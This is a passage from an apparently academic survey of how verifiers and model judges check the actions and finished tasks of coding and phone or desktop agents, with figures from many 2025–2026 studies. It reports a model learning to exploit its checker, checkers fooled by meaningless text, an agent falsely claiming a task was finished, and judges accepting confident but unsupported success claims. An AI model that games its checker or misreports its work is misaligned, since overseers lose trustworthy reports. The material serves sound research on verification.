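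A checker that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can be worse for training a model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a small language model to verify answers, and it became better at recognising right ones. But when they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit the checker, and the best average score was 55.6, barely above the result with rule-based checking alone. Checkers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool, sometimes with meaningless text. One that gave its verdict directly was harder to fool, and a model trained with it showed no sign of exploiting it.

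Adding tests requires a source of correct outputs. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write tests for 114 programming problems. On inputs for which three accepted programs gave the same output, one model's expected output matched it 28 percent of the time and the other's 50 percent. Larger models would probably do better, but the results show how badly the oracle problem can affect automatic test writing.

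A common way to get expected outputs for generated tests is to run an accepted program and treat its output as correct. Liang and colleagues found that this exaggerated the benefit of one test-generation method by 9 to 15 percentage points. Many of the generated inputs broke the problem's rules, for instance by falling outside the permitted range. A program can return anything for such an input, so a test based on it may reject correct programs.

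Tests based on the current code can also treat its bugs as correct behaviour, as in the leap-year example. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects, choosing faults that the existing tests didn't catch. A language model then wrote new tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 2.4 to 4.8 percent of the new tests exposed the fault, while 8 to 17 percent required the faulty behaviour to pass.

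Yu and colleagues avoided this difficulty because they already had a human fix for every problem and could check their new tests against it. A user who asks an agent to repair a new bug doesn't have a fix to check against, so the quality of any added tests depends on how well their author understood the description. A model that tests its own patch can repeat its mistake in the tests, as happened with CodeT.

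## Whether carrying out a screen action shows that it was the right one

A programmer testing a new function can write down what it should return. A GUI agent partway through ordering a coffee can tap a button and look at the page that follows, but nobody has specified what that page should contain. Wu and colleagues expect verifiers to work for screen actions because a phone can execute them. Their argument therefore depends on how much an agent can learn from the resulting page, and their own experiments only partly support it.

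### How BacktrackAgent checks an action

In BacktrackAgent, a generator model takes the task, the current page and the earlier actions, then proposes a click, a scroll, some text to type, or an announcement that the task is complete. The system carries out the action, obtains the next page and runs two checks. A fixed rule tests whether the action was valid and whether the page changed. A trained model, the "judger", is given the pages before and after the action and answers yes or no to whether the action helps with the task. If either check fails, a third model, the "reflector", is given the failed attempts and the latest result page and proposes a different action. The system allows up to three revisions per step.

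Wu and colleagues use "verifier" only for the fixed rule. In the broader sense, the judger is also a verifier, and it does most of the checking.

In the paper's main example, a user wants a large black tea latte with extra vanilla syrup. On the product page, the agent taps a plus sign, which raises the order to two cups. The tap passes the rule because it was valid and the page changed, but the judger rejects it because the user asked for one cup. The reflector then tries the extra-large size, which the judger also rejects, and then scrolls to find the syrup. The rule can catch only taps that are invalid or do nothing, so it misses wrong taps that change the page.

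### Which check helped

Wu and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it. They used 2,689 test tasks from Mobile3M, a dataset of phone app pages:

| Version of BacktrackAgent | Task success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54.11% |
| Without the rule | 53.66% |
| Without the judger | 48.79% |
| Without any checking or revision | 48.46% |
| Full system, with simulated result pages | 49.16% |

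Removing the judger lowered performance by 5.32 points, while removing the rule lowered it by 0.45, or about 12 tasks. The rule comes closest to relying on execution alone because it checks only whether something happened, like a software test that passes any program that doesn't crash. Its small contribution is evidence against the simplest version of the executability view, although Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a better agent proposes fewer invalid actions.

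The last row is the best evidence in favour of the view. In that version, the judger and reflector were given only the current page with the action drawn on it, such as a red box around the button to click, and not the page that resulted. Checking and revision then added only 0.70 points, compared with 5.65 when the models were given the result pages. The tasks were the same, so almost five points came from including the result pages. The reflector was given those pages too, so part of this gain may come from better replacement actions rather than better detection of mistakes.

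A second dataset, Auto-UI, contains no result pages for wrong actions, so Wu and colleagues had to simulate all of them. The full system still reproduced the whole demonstrated sequence on 29.7 percent of tasks, compared with 25.8 percent for its generator alone. Extra training may explain some of the difference, but a judge seems to be of some use even without access to the actual results.

Even with result pages, the two checks missed more than half of the mistakes. They caught 44 percent of the wrong actions on Mobile3M, and 75 percent of the actions they flagged were wrong. As shares of all actions, the verdicts were:

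| | Action was wrong | Action was right |
|---|---|---|
| Checks rejected it | 8.48% | 2.81% |
| Checks accepted it | 10.98% | 77.73% |

The check passed 56 percent of wrong actions and rejected only 3.5 percent of right ones. About 81 percent of all actions were right, compared with 88 percent of those that passed, so a pass added little evidence that an action was right.

Revision corrected 2.37 percent of all actions and introduced errors in 0.78 percent, a net gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Task success rose by more than that because tasks averaged about five steps and one wrong step can make a task fail.

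BacktrackAgent did better on clicks than ReachAgent, an earlier agent by some of the same researchers, but its accuracy on typed text was lower, at 86.8 percent compared with 88.8. Wu and colleagues explain that a page barely changes when someone types into it, and that revision tends to replace the typed words with words from the task. Typing made up less than 5 percent of actions, so the drop is based on few cases, but the explanation is plausible. A search box containing "black tea" looks much like one containing "black tea latte", and the difference may matter only once the search runs.

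### Result pages from a recording

The real result pages came from Mobile3M, which explored 49 apps in advance, trying the available actions on each page and storing the pages that followed as a graph. When BacktrackAgent "executes" a tap, it looks up the stored page instead of tapping on a live phone. An action that isn't in the graph counts as invalid.

In a recording of an app, the system can go back without having to undo anything. When the judger rejects the tap that ordered a second cup, the system returns to the stored page with one cup. On a phone, the second cup would stay in the order until the agent removed it, and pressing the back button might not do that. The Mobile3M experiments therefore test whether the system can notice a mistake and choose a different action, but not whether it can undo the mistake's effects. The recording gives every attempt the same starting point, as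 a fresh process does for a program, but a live app usually doesn't.

The measure of success is also narrow, since it only checks whether an attempt reached the final page of the reference solution, whatever route it took and whatever it did next. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user asks for today's gold price and the agent searches for "Gold Price" without "Today's", which counts as a success. That seems fair, but an agent that reached the right page and then undid its work would also succeed by this measure.

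### When the phone accepts a tap but nothing happens

On a live phone, an agent first has to find out whether its action did anything. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that users install as an Android app, and notes that a success report from Android means only that the system accepted the operation. Some lists ignored taps that came from software instead of a finger, and one app dropped presses of 50 milliseconds or longer just after it launched. An agent that trusts Android's report would carry on as if those taps had worked.

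Coati checks an action's effect on the screen. In its faster mode, it compares the screen before and after the action and searches for changes on or beside the target, such as a switch that moved or a counter that went up. Even a tiny change counts, which should help with the typing problem. In its slower mode, the agent predicts the outcome of each action, and a second model compares the prediction with the new screen. The second model can report success, failure, a drift to the wrong place, an unexpected change, or uncertainty. If the result is uncertain, the agent checks again without assuming that the action worked.

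The prediction gives an expected result for the next page, which the coffee order lacked. But the agent writes the prediction itself, so the check has the same weakness as tests that a model writes for its own code. An agent that misreads "three copies" as two will predict an order of two, see two on the screen, and record a success.

Ying and colleagues tested Coati on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps that scores agents by the final state of the apps. Of Coati's claims to have finished a task, 9 of 112 (8.0 percent) were false without its checks and 16 of 299 (5.4 percent) were false with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The checks also didn't raise the success rate, which was 89.7 percent in a single trial without them and averaged 86.5 percent over three trials with them. Coati ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model than BacktrackAgent's, and may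 have made fewer mistakes for a checker to catch.

A task can also fail when every tap has its intended effect. Asked to hide every listing marked "Sold", an early version of Coati hid one of six and reported that it had finished. The other five were further down the list, and a model that checked the final screen accepted the claim. Ying and colleagues then had Coati record which items it had handled and whether it had reached the end of the list. With that record, it succeeded in all five runs.

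### Valid actions that earn no credit

Developers often judge single steps against demonstrations, in which a person or program completes the task and records each action. In training, they can reward an agent whenever it chooses the demonstrated action. They compute this reward by comparing the proposed action with the recorded one, without executing anything, much as a mathematics checker compares a number with an answer key.

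Unlike most word problems, though, a screen often allows several right answers. If the demonstrator opened a settings page through a menu, an agent that finds the page by searching gets no reward, although both routes work. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call such rewards "partially verifiable". In a given situation s, let ã(s) be the demonstrated action and A*(s) the set of all actions that would advance the task. An action a earns

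r(s, a) = 1 if a = ã(s), and 0 otherwise.

A reward of 1 means that a belongs to A*(s), but a may also belong to A*(s) when the reward is 0. In the terms that Barr and colleagues use for test oracles, the check is sound but not complete. Its soundness also depends on accurate demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues found errors in roughly 20 percent of the action types and coordinates in AndroidControl, a public dataset.

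Wu and colleagues trained BacktrackAgent's judger on labels that counted a generated action as wrong if it didn't match the reference, so some useful alternatives were probably labeled as mistakes. The error-detection results use the same standard. The actual false positive rate could therefore be lower than 56 percent, because some of the "wrong" actions that the checks accepted may have been fine.

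Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound that shows how loosely matching is tied to finishing a task:

probability of success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average probability that the agent picks the demonstrated action, and η is the probability that it picks a valid alternative. C grows as the agent strays into situations that were rare in the demonstrations. The bound assumes that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action and that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the demonstrations.

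An agent might match the demonstration 90 percent of the time on a ten-step task with C equal to 1. If all its other actions are mistakes, the bound is 1 − 10 × 0.10 = 0, which guarantees nothing. If four-fifths of its other actions are valid alternatives, the bound is 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8, even though the matching score is the same. This ambiguity doesn't arise in a mathematics problem with one right answer, and mistakes don't accumulate over a series of actions because the model submits its answer once.

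Yang and colleagues reduced the training penalty for actions that didn't match, especially where few of the model's attempts matched, since a mismatch is then less likely to be a real mistake. This change raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success on AndroidWorld from 39.1 to 42.6 percent, a gain of about four tasks. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between matching scores and success on live tasks was 0.89 with this penalty and 0.63 without it. Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while performance on live tasks got worse.

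The flawed reward was still useful. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 percent on AndroidWorld after imitation training alone and 25.2 percent after reinforcement learning with the step rewards. No live app ran during training. A check that is too unreliable to settle whether one tap was right can still improve a model over thousands of taps, much as GRPO can tolerate random errors.

### Judging an action before taking it

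*V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around a verifier that judges actions before they are carried out. If seeing the result were essential, such a verifier should do badly. At each step, a program lists the available actions, about 50 on average, and a language model answers yes or no when asked whether each one would help with the task. Each action is scored from the model's probabilities for the two answers, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

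Without special training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved none of the AndroidWorld tasks this way. After Dai and colleagues trained it on about 110,000 pairs, each containing a right and a wrong action for the same screen, it solved 59.5 percent. They also compared three ways of using a smaller training set. Scoring every action gave a success rate of 47.4 percent, picking one from a numbered list gave 35.8 percent, and writing the action out gave 27.4 percent.

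Judging actions in advance can therefore work well. The comparison doesn't prove that judging is easier than choosing, because the scoring model also had far more training examples from the same data. A screen with 50 possible actions supplies 49 training pairs for a model that scores actions but only one example for a model that writes them.

V-Droid also uses the results of execution, but only for later decisions. Before each decision, it reads a GPT-4 summary of what its earlier actions did. When Dai and colleagues replaced the summary with a bare list of past actions, success fell from 59.5 to 40.0 percent. With simple rule-based descriptions of how the screen changed, it was 46.1 percent. GPT-4's reasoning probably accounts for part of the difference, but knowing what earlier actions did seems to help a good deal.

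Dai and colleagues also trained the model to recognise its mistakes and reverse its last action, for example by going back or clearing text it had typed. This raised the success rate from 52.2 to 59.5 percent. In one test, where the user wanted to see a file's properties, V-Droid opened the file, went back, and then pressed and held the file's name to reach the right menu.

In *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o review an agent's actions either before or after the agent took them. On simple tasks, reviewing afterwards was more accurate because the model could see the resulting screen. This advantage shrank on longer tasks, though when GPT-4o reviewed actions beforehand, it wrongly rejected 60 percent of correct attempts. Lee and colleagues point out that predicting what a tap will do can be as hard as choosing the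 tap.

Their own system, VeriSafe Agent, avoids this guesswork. The app's developer adds a few lines of code that work out what a tap would change before the app carries it out. GPT-4o translates the user's request into logical conditions, and a program checks the expected change against them. For "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", the main rule is roughly:

name = R and date = today and time < 19:00 and a table is available → reserve

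If the agent has selected restaurant S, the first condition is false. At most steps the system only warns the agent, because a correct sequence can pass through states that look wrong. For example, someone buying three apples may have to add them one at a time. The system blocks the reservation itself until every condition holds.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 150 correct attempts and 150 that they had made wrong by changing the instruction. The best version, which used a stored list of relevant conditions for each instruction, rejected four of the correct attempts and accepted one of the wrong ones. The version without such a list made more mistakes. The system's messages also helped an agent that had solved 10 of 25 difficult tasks. The agent solved 9 of the other 15 with messages from the basic version, 13 with messages from the better one, and none with GPT-4o's reviews.

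These error rates are far better than BacktrackAgent's, but they required manual annotation. Lee and colleagues couldn't change the code of commercial apps, so they marked up the screens of 18 apps by hand to record what each action would change. The system's accuracy depends on those annotations and on GPT-4o's translation of the request, and a single wrong condition could block the right action every time.

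### Actions that can't be undone

The coffee order ends with a tap on the payment button. BacktrackAgent checks the tap only after making it, which is harmless in a recording, but on a real phone the customer would already have paid. V-Droid's reverse actions wouldn't help either, since going back from a confirmation page doesn't cancel a payment or recall a sent message.

AlphaCode could test so many programs because a bad one did no harm. An agent that is about to pay or send a message has to judge that action without seeing its result. It can't check the action by executing it first, which seriously limits the comparison with programming.

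But the earlier steps of a purchase can usually be undone, and they leave evidence on the screen. An agent can choose the items, fill in the address and select a quantity, then compare the completed form with the request before placing the order. Ying and colleagues built this check into Coati. Before the agent taps a button labelled something like "submit", "send" or "pay", a model checks whether the screen shows every value the task requires. In a test on a phone, the check stopped an order for two copies when the task called for three.

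Both systems first have to recognise which actions are irreversible. Coati judges this by the label, so it could miss a button marked "Continue" that also charges a card. VeriSafe Agent relies on the agent to mark its own action as critical. If the agent doesn't recognise that a tap will place an order, it gets only a warning, which it can override by repeating the tap.

Some outcomes, such as whether a restaurant confirms a booking, are known only after the action is complete. For these cases, VeriSafe Agent lets developers report the new state afterwards, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

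The harm from a wrong verdict also differs between steps. If a checker wrongly accepts a scroll, the agent wastes a few seconds, but a wrongly accepted payment may be hard to recover. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer occasional false alarms to harmful actions. Suppose an agent is about to make 10,000 payments, of which 200 are wrong. A checker with the error rates of VeriSafe Agent's best version would let one or two of the wrong payments through and stop about 260 correct ones. Most people would probably accept these false alarms if each one only meant confirming a payment, but few would want to confirm every scroll.

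## Whether screenshots are enough to judge a finished task

To train an agent on its own attempts, a developer must judge each one after it ends. Often the trajectory is the only evidence available, so the developer has a vision-language model read it and decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Wu and colleagues assume that people or models can observe the effects of an agent's actions. If so, a capable model should be able to find those effects in the screenshots.

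Some audits of model judges are encouraging. Annotators confirmed 475 of the 480 attempts that a judge had accepted in *CUA-Universe* (2026), and 87 of 100 in *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). But such audits measure precision, the share of accepted attempts that were successful, which depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the judge. Wei and colleagues also had a model rewrite each task description to fit what the agent had done, which probably made success more common. A fair comparison needs every judge to assess the same attempts, including many failures.

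### Twenty-seven judges on the same attempts

Sun and colleagues made such a comparison with OSReward, a collection of 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The agents succeeded in 440 attempts and failed in 579. Each of 27 models then judged every attempt from its last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning.

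The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7 percent of the time. It accepted 11 percent of the failed attempts and rejected 9 percent of the successful ones. The least accurate, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted more than half of the failed attempts.

Sun and colleagues also selected 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the human annotators had disagreed. About 70 percent of these were failures. The best judge's accuracy fell to 69.7 percent, which is what a judge would get by answering "fail" every time, and the average judge's accuracy fell to 52 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the best judge, which recognised about 70 percent of both the successes and the failures, because always answering "fail" would miss every success. Because the researchers chose these cases for their difficulty, 89.7 percent is a better guide to ordinary performance.

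Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges. Two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of unfinished tasks. In one such case, the task required the agent to run `git status`. The command never appeared on screen, but several judges believed the agent's account and passed the attempt.

Adding more judges hardly helped, because they tended to fail on the same attempts. A majority vote of the top three gained about one point over the best single judge. On 99 percent of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but there is no way to tell which one from a vote.

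Training helped more. Sun and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on. This cut the share of failed attempts it accepted from 40 to 14 percent, but raised the share of successful attempts it rejected from 1 to 13 percent. Its accuracy of 86.1 percent is below the best judge's, but the roughly 51,000 verdicts needed for a modest training run would cost about $68 with this model, compared with $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

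### What the judges relied on

Sun and colleagues varied the evidence shown to judges to find out what drives their verdicts. Showing the last three screenshots instead of the last five, or the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen produced no trend. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7 percent of the verdicts. They conclude that judges follow the agent's narrative more than the screen, and that this is why a confident claim of success can fool them. Jain and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about a model that judged code patches.

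This interpretation goes beyond the results. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its list of actions lowered the score by 1.8 points. Most of the drop therefore came from removing the actions, which are a different kind of evidence from claims. If an agent typed a date into a form ten pages earlier, the action list may be the only place where the date still appears. The drop was several times larger on websites, where typed text often matters in this way. So the experiment shows that the last few screenshots leave out a great deal, but it doesn't measure how often judges believe a false claim.

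Judges are also lenient when there is no account of the work to believe. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. Pairing a recording with the other instruction gives an example of competent work that doesn't satisfy the request. In one 115-step example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports the design as requested.

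On the 528 most difficult items, Qwen 3.6 35B accepted 56 percent of the mismatched recordings when it received the whole record at once. GPT-5.5 accepted 19 percent, but it also rejected 44 percent of the correct ones. No agent had claimed success in these recordings, so misplaced trust in an agent's account can't fully explain why judges are lenient. A judge may see orderly work that reaches an end and fail to compare the details with the instruction.

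Screenshots matter more than the OSReward experiment suggests. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 human-labelled attempts at phone tasks. Increasing the number of screenshots from one to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the agent's reasoning gave only a modest gain. A simple judge with 48 screenshots and the list of actions reached 90.9 percent accuracy.

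The results probably differ partly because Wang and colleagues spread their screenshots evenly over the attempt, while Sun and colleagues tested one to sixteen screenshots taken only from the end, where extra ones often repeat what the last one shows. Phone tasks may also be easier to judge. Among Sun and colleagues' hard cases, judges did best on phones and worst on Windows.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

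A judge can go wrong because the screenshots don't show the relevant fact, or because it misses a fact they do show. The pentagon is visible, so a more careful judge could catch it. A more careful judge could also catch the error in an OSReward spreadsheet task, where the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero from nonzero data.

Judges often appear to misread screenshots. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 58 to 72 percent of the time when it received the raw screenshots, and 89 to 97 percent of the time on the same attempts when the system first extracted the relevant evidence from them. The raw screenshots therefore already contained the information the judge needed. Extraction can also lose information. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted notes left out the visual details.

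Sometimes a screenshot doesn't show the state of the program being judged. *WindowsWorld* (2026) traces some wrong acceptances to windows that covered the program's real state, and some wrong rejections to agents that reached the right state and then minimised the window.

Long tasks make both problems worse. When Sun and colleagues ran judges on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with its own checking scripts, accuracy fell from 76 to 57 percent once an attempt passed 16 steps, and the false positive rate rose from 20 to 37 percent. They attribute this to the last five screenshots not showing everything a long task required. The scripts are also sometimes wrong, so some of these disagreements may not be judge errors.

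One remedy is to let the judge search the whole record, which helps some models. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 tools for opening any screenshot or action, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) rose from 68.6 to 80.9 percent on the difficult items. But with tools, Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6 to 70.4 percent.

Searching the screenshots can't recover a fact that none of them shows. If an agent saves a file and never reopens it, the screenshots may show the "Saved" message but not the file's contents. Such hidden state is the main reason some newer judges operate the software themselves to gather more evidence. Wu and colleagues' premise fails here because the action had an effect that nobody observed.

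### Looking for evidence one criterion at a time

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge from Microsoft that searches more systematically. Their Universal Verifier works on web tasks in six main stages:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task description. It doesn't see the attempt, so it can't tailor the criteria to what the agent did.
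2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion.
3. The system keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and a model extracts the evidence they contain.
4. A model scores the rubric from the action history alone, then again with the screenshots. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
5. A model looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
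6. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

In one example, an agent reported that an image-captioning system had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent, but the verifier found that the page the agent had visited gave 2.8 percent. The search takes many model calls, with 65 for a typical attempt that had 47 screenshots and three criteria.

Rosset and colleagues compared this system with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge looks at the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its list of actions. WebJudge extracts key points from the task, picks the most relevant screenshots, and reads them with the full list of actions.

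They measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each call 20 percent of attempts successful. If they each picked that 20 percent at random, they would agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of attempts. If they agree on 88 percent, kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63.

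The researchers used 140 attempts that Microsoft's own annotators had labelled and 106 that the company Browserbase had labelled:

| Judge | Labels | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | Microsoft | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Microsoft | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | Microsoft | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
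| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | Browserbase | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Browserbase | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | Browserbase | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepted a failed attempt, but it rejected about 30 percent of the successful ones. Its newer underlying model explains only part of its advantage over WebJudge. When WebJudge also ran on GPT-5.2, its false positive rate on the Browserbase attempts was still 0.26 and its kappa was 0.31.

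The Browserbase figures are the better guide to performance on new tasks, because the researchers designed their system by repeatedly testing versions of it on the Microsoft set.

Such differences can greatly change an agent's reported success rate. Fara-7B, a small agent, completed 74.6 percent of tasks on the WebVoyager benchmark according to the benchmark's own judge, but only 37.9 percent according to the Universal Verifier.

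### When people disagree about success

All these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but the annotators often disagreed. Two Browserbase annotators labelled each attempt, first without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and then after seeing the verdict and its reasons. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57 before they saw the verdict and 0.53 after. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier, with a kappa of 0.58, agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

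That holds only for people who have seen the verdict, because the 0.58 comes from the second round of labels. Against the first round, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, and it missed 62 percent of the attempts the annotators considered successful.

Between the rounds, annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected plain mistakes. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, and an annotator had passed an attempt although a cheaper car was visible in the results. But annotators may also have deferred to a detailed and confident explanation. The study had no group that took a second look without seeing the verdict, so it can't separate the two effects.

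In other cases, the verdict depends on what counts as success. In one, an agent listed the services available at a UPS collection point. They were normal UPS services, but no screenshot showed that this location offered them. Examining the screenshots more closely can't settle whether the answer should pass, because that depends on whether the standard accepts claims that are probably true but unsupported.

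Rosset and colleagues had to make many decisions about what counts as completing a task. They assume that someone who asks for a table through the booking site Resy will usually accept one through its competitor OpenTable. For a task to buy a face wash on Amazon, the rubric required the agent to stop before completing the purchase, though some users would have expected the product to arrive. They applied their rules to 30 attempts that another research team's annotators had passed and counted eight as failures.

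People disagree much less about mathematics answers than about whether a screen task was completed. Workers who re-solved problems for GSM8K disagreed on 1.7 percent of them, while pairs of annotators disagreed on about 20 percent of the Browserbase attempts, 17 percent of the OSReward attempts and 12 percent of Wang and colleagues' phone tasks. For OSReward, reviewers discarded nearly half of about 1,500 proposed instructions, partly to eliminate ambiguity, but the three annotators were still not unanimous on a quarter of the attempts.

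Some of this disagreement comes from people overlooking things in long records, as with the Porsche. The rest comes from ambiguous instructions. Both make it hard to tell whether a judge that disagrees with the human label is wrong. They also support the view that verifiers work in mathematics in large part because people agree on the standards, since GUI tasks are fully executable but still lack agreed standards.

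### How often an accepted attempt is right

Training on an agent's own successes requires a judge whose acceptances are mostly right. The precision formula shows how hard this is when the agent usually fails. With the Browserbase error rates, precision would be:

| Judge | Agent succeeds 10% of the time | Agent succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 14% | 59% |
| WebJudge | 20% | 69% |
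| Universal Verifier | 49% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 attempts with 100 successes, WebJudge would accept 88 successes and 360 failures, while the Universal Verifier would accept 69 successes and 72 failures. About half of the examples the developer got from the Universal Verifier would therefore still be failures, compared with about 80% of those from WebJudge.

Using the first round of human labels instead would give a similar precision of 46 percent, because the verifier accepted a smaller share of both failures and successes on those labels. The small sample matters more, because the false positive rate of 0.08 represents about seven wrong acceptances among roughly 90 failures. If the true rate were 0.04, precision would rise to 66 percent.

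In this situation, the developer can tolerate the verifier missing 30 percent of successes, because running the agent again can replace them. But the developer has no easy way to find the failures that the verifier accepted.

The gap between the judges is smaller for reinforcement learning. If their errors were random, Gupta and Joshi's formula implies that 61 percent of the learning signal would remain with the Universal Verifier and 48 percent with WebJudge. But judges' errors on screen tasks don't look random, because different models tend to accept the same unfinished attempts. This suggests that those attempts share features an agent could learn to produce.

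### Judging from the screen alone

One way to protect a judge from an agent's claims is to withhold them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge called ExeVRM that receives the instruction and a video with one frame for each step, but not a list of the agent's actions or the agent's reasoning.

Most public recordings show successful work, so the researchers needed failures to train on. For many recordings, they had GPT-5.2 write a different instruction that was plausible for the same program but didn't match what the recording showed. They also used 30 agents' real attempts at OSWorld tasks.

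A long video at readable resolution takes too much memory, and shrinking the frames makes small text illegible. ExeVRM therefore drops large uniform areas, such as an empty desktop, and any patch that is nearly identical to the last version it kept. If an agent changes one cell in a spreadsheet, the cell stays in the input and most of the unchanged toolbar is dropped.

The 8-billion-parameter version judged 84.7 percent of 789 test videos correctly, up from 67.7 percent before training. Seed-2.0 Pro reached 80.3 percent and GPT-5.2 reached 75.0 percent. The trained model accepted 87.7 percent of the successful attempts. So the screen alone provides enough information for most verdicts, at least when the judge sees every step and has been trained to judge.

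The test somewhat favors ExeVRM. In three of its four groups, the failures are mainly successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction, and the researchers made most of the failures in ExeVRM's training data the same way. On the fourth group, which contains real agents' attempts at ten OSWorld tasks, ExeVRM scored 82.5 percent, behind Seed-2.0 Pro at 85.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.6.

Song and colleagues also report that ExeVRM performs much better than judges that see only one or two screenshots. This comparison is hard to interpret because only ExeVRM had special training. The reported scores on Mac and Windows tasks also imply that about three-quarters of the attempts the other judges assessed were successes, compared with half of those ExeVRM assessed.

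ExeVRM's precision was 82.9 percent on the 789 items, about half of which were successes. If the agent succeeded only 10 percent of the time and ExeVRM's error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 35 percent. False positives therefore remain a problem even when the verifier doesn't see the agent's narrative.

### Correcting the reward for known errors

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, accept that the judge will make mistakes and adjust the reward to allow for them. Their judge, the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B, sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. It returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. They estimate its error rates on a separate set of tasks with human labels, then replace each verdict with

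corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Suppose the judge accepts 20 percent of failed attempts and rejects 20 percent of successful ones. The reward is then (1 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.33 for an acceptance and −0.33 for a rejection. A failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of receiving 1.33 and an 80 percent chance of receiving −0.33, so its average reward is 0. A successful attempt has the opposite chances, so its average reward is 1. Over many attempts, the errors cancel out and the agent receives, on average, the same reward a perfect judge would give.

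This works only if FPR + FNR is less than 1, which means the judge does better than guessing. It also requires accurate estimates of both rates, and the rates must stay the same across tasks and throughout training.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained an agent called UI-TARS with the raw verdicts and with the corrected ones, using a separate model for each operating system:

| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
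|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Even the raw verdicts helped on all three benchmarks, by 7.5 points on average, although the judge saw only one screenshot. The correction added another 5.1 points.

It is unclear why the correction helped. It gives every acceptance the same higher number and every rejection the same lower one, so it can't identify which acceptances were wrong. It would have no effect with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group anyway. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, for which the size of the rewards can matter in practice, but they acknowledge that this rescaling makes no difference in expectation to training methods of this type. The gain may therefore come more from steadier training than from removing the judge's bias.

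Improving the judge's accuracy is a more reliable way to improve agents. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on AndroidWorld with different judges, the more accurate judges produced better agents.

The assumption of fixed error rates is also doubtful for the error that screen judges make most. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that an agent visits different screens as it improves, which can change how often the judge is wrong. If the agent learns to end on a confirmation page that the judge tends to accept, the false positive rate will rise above the estimate, and failed attempts will earn a positive reward on average even after the correction.

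## Whether checking the software behind the screen restores the advantage

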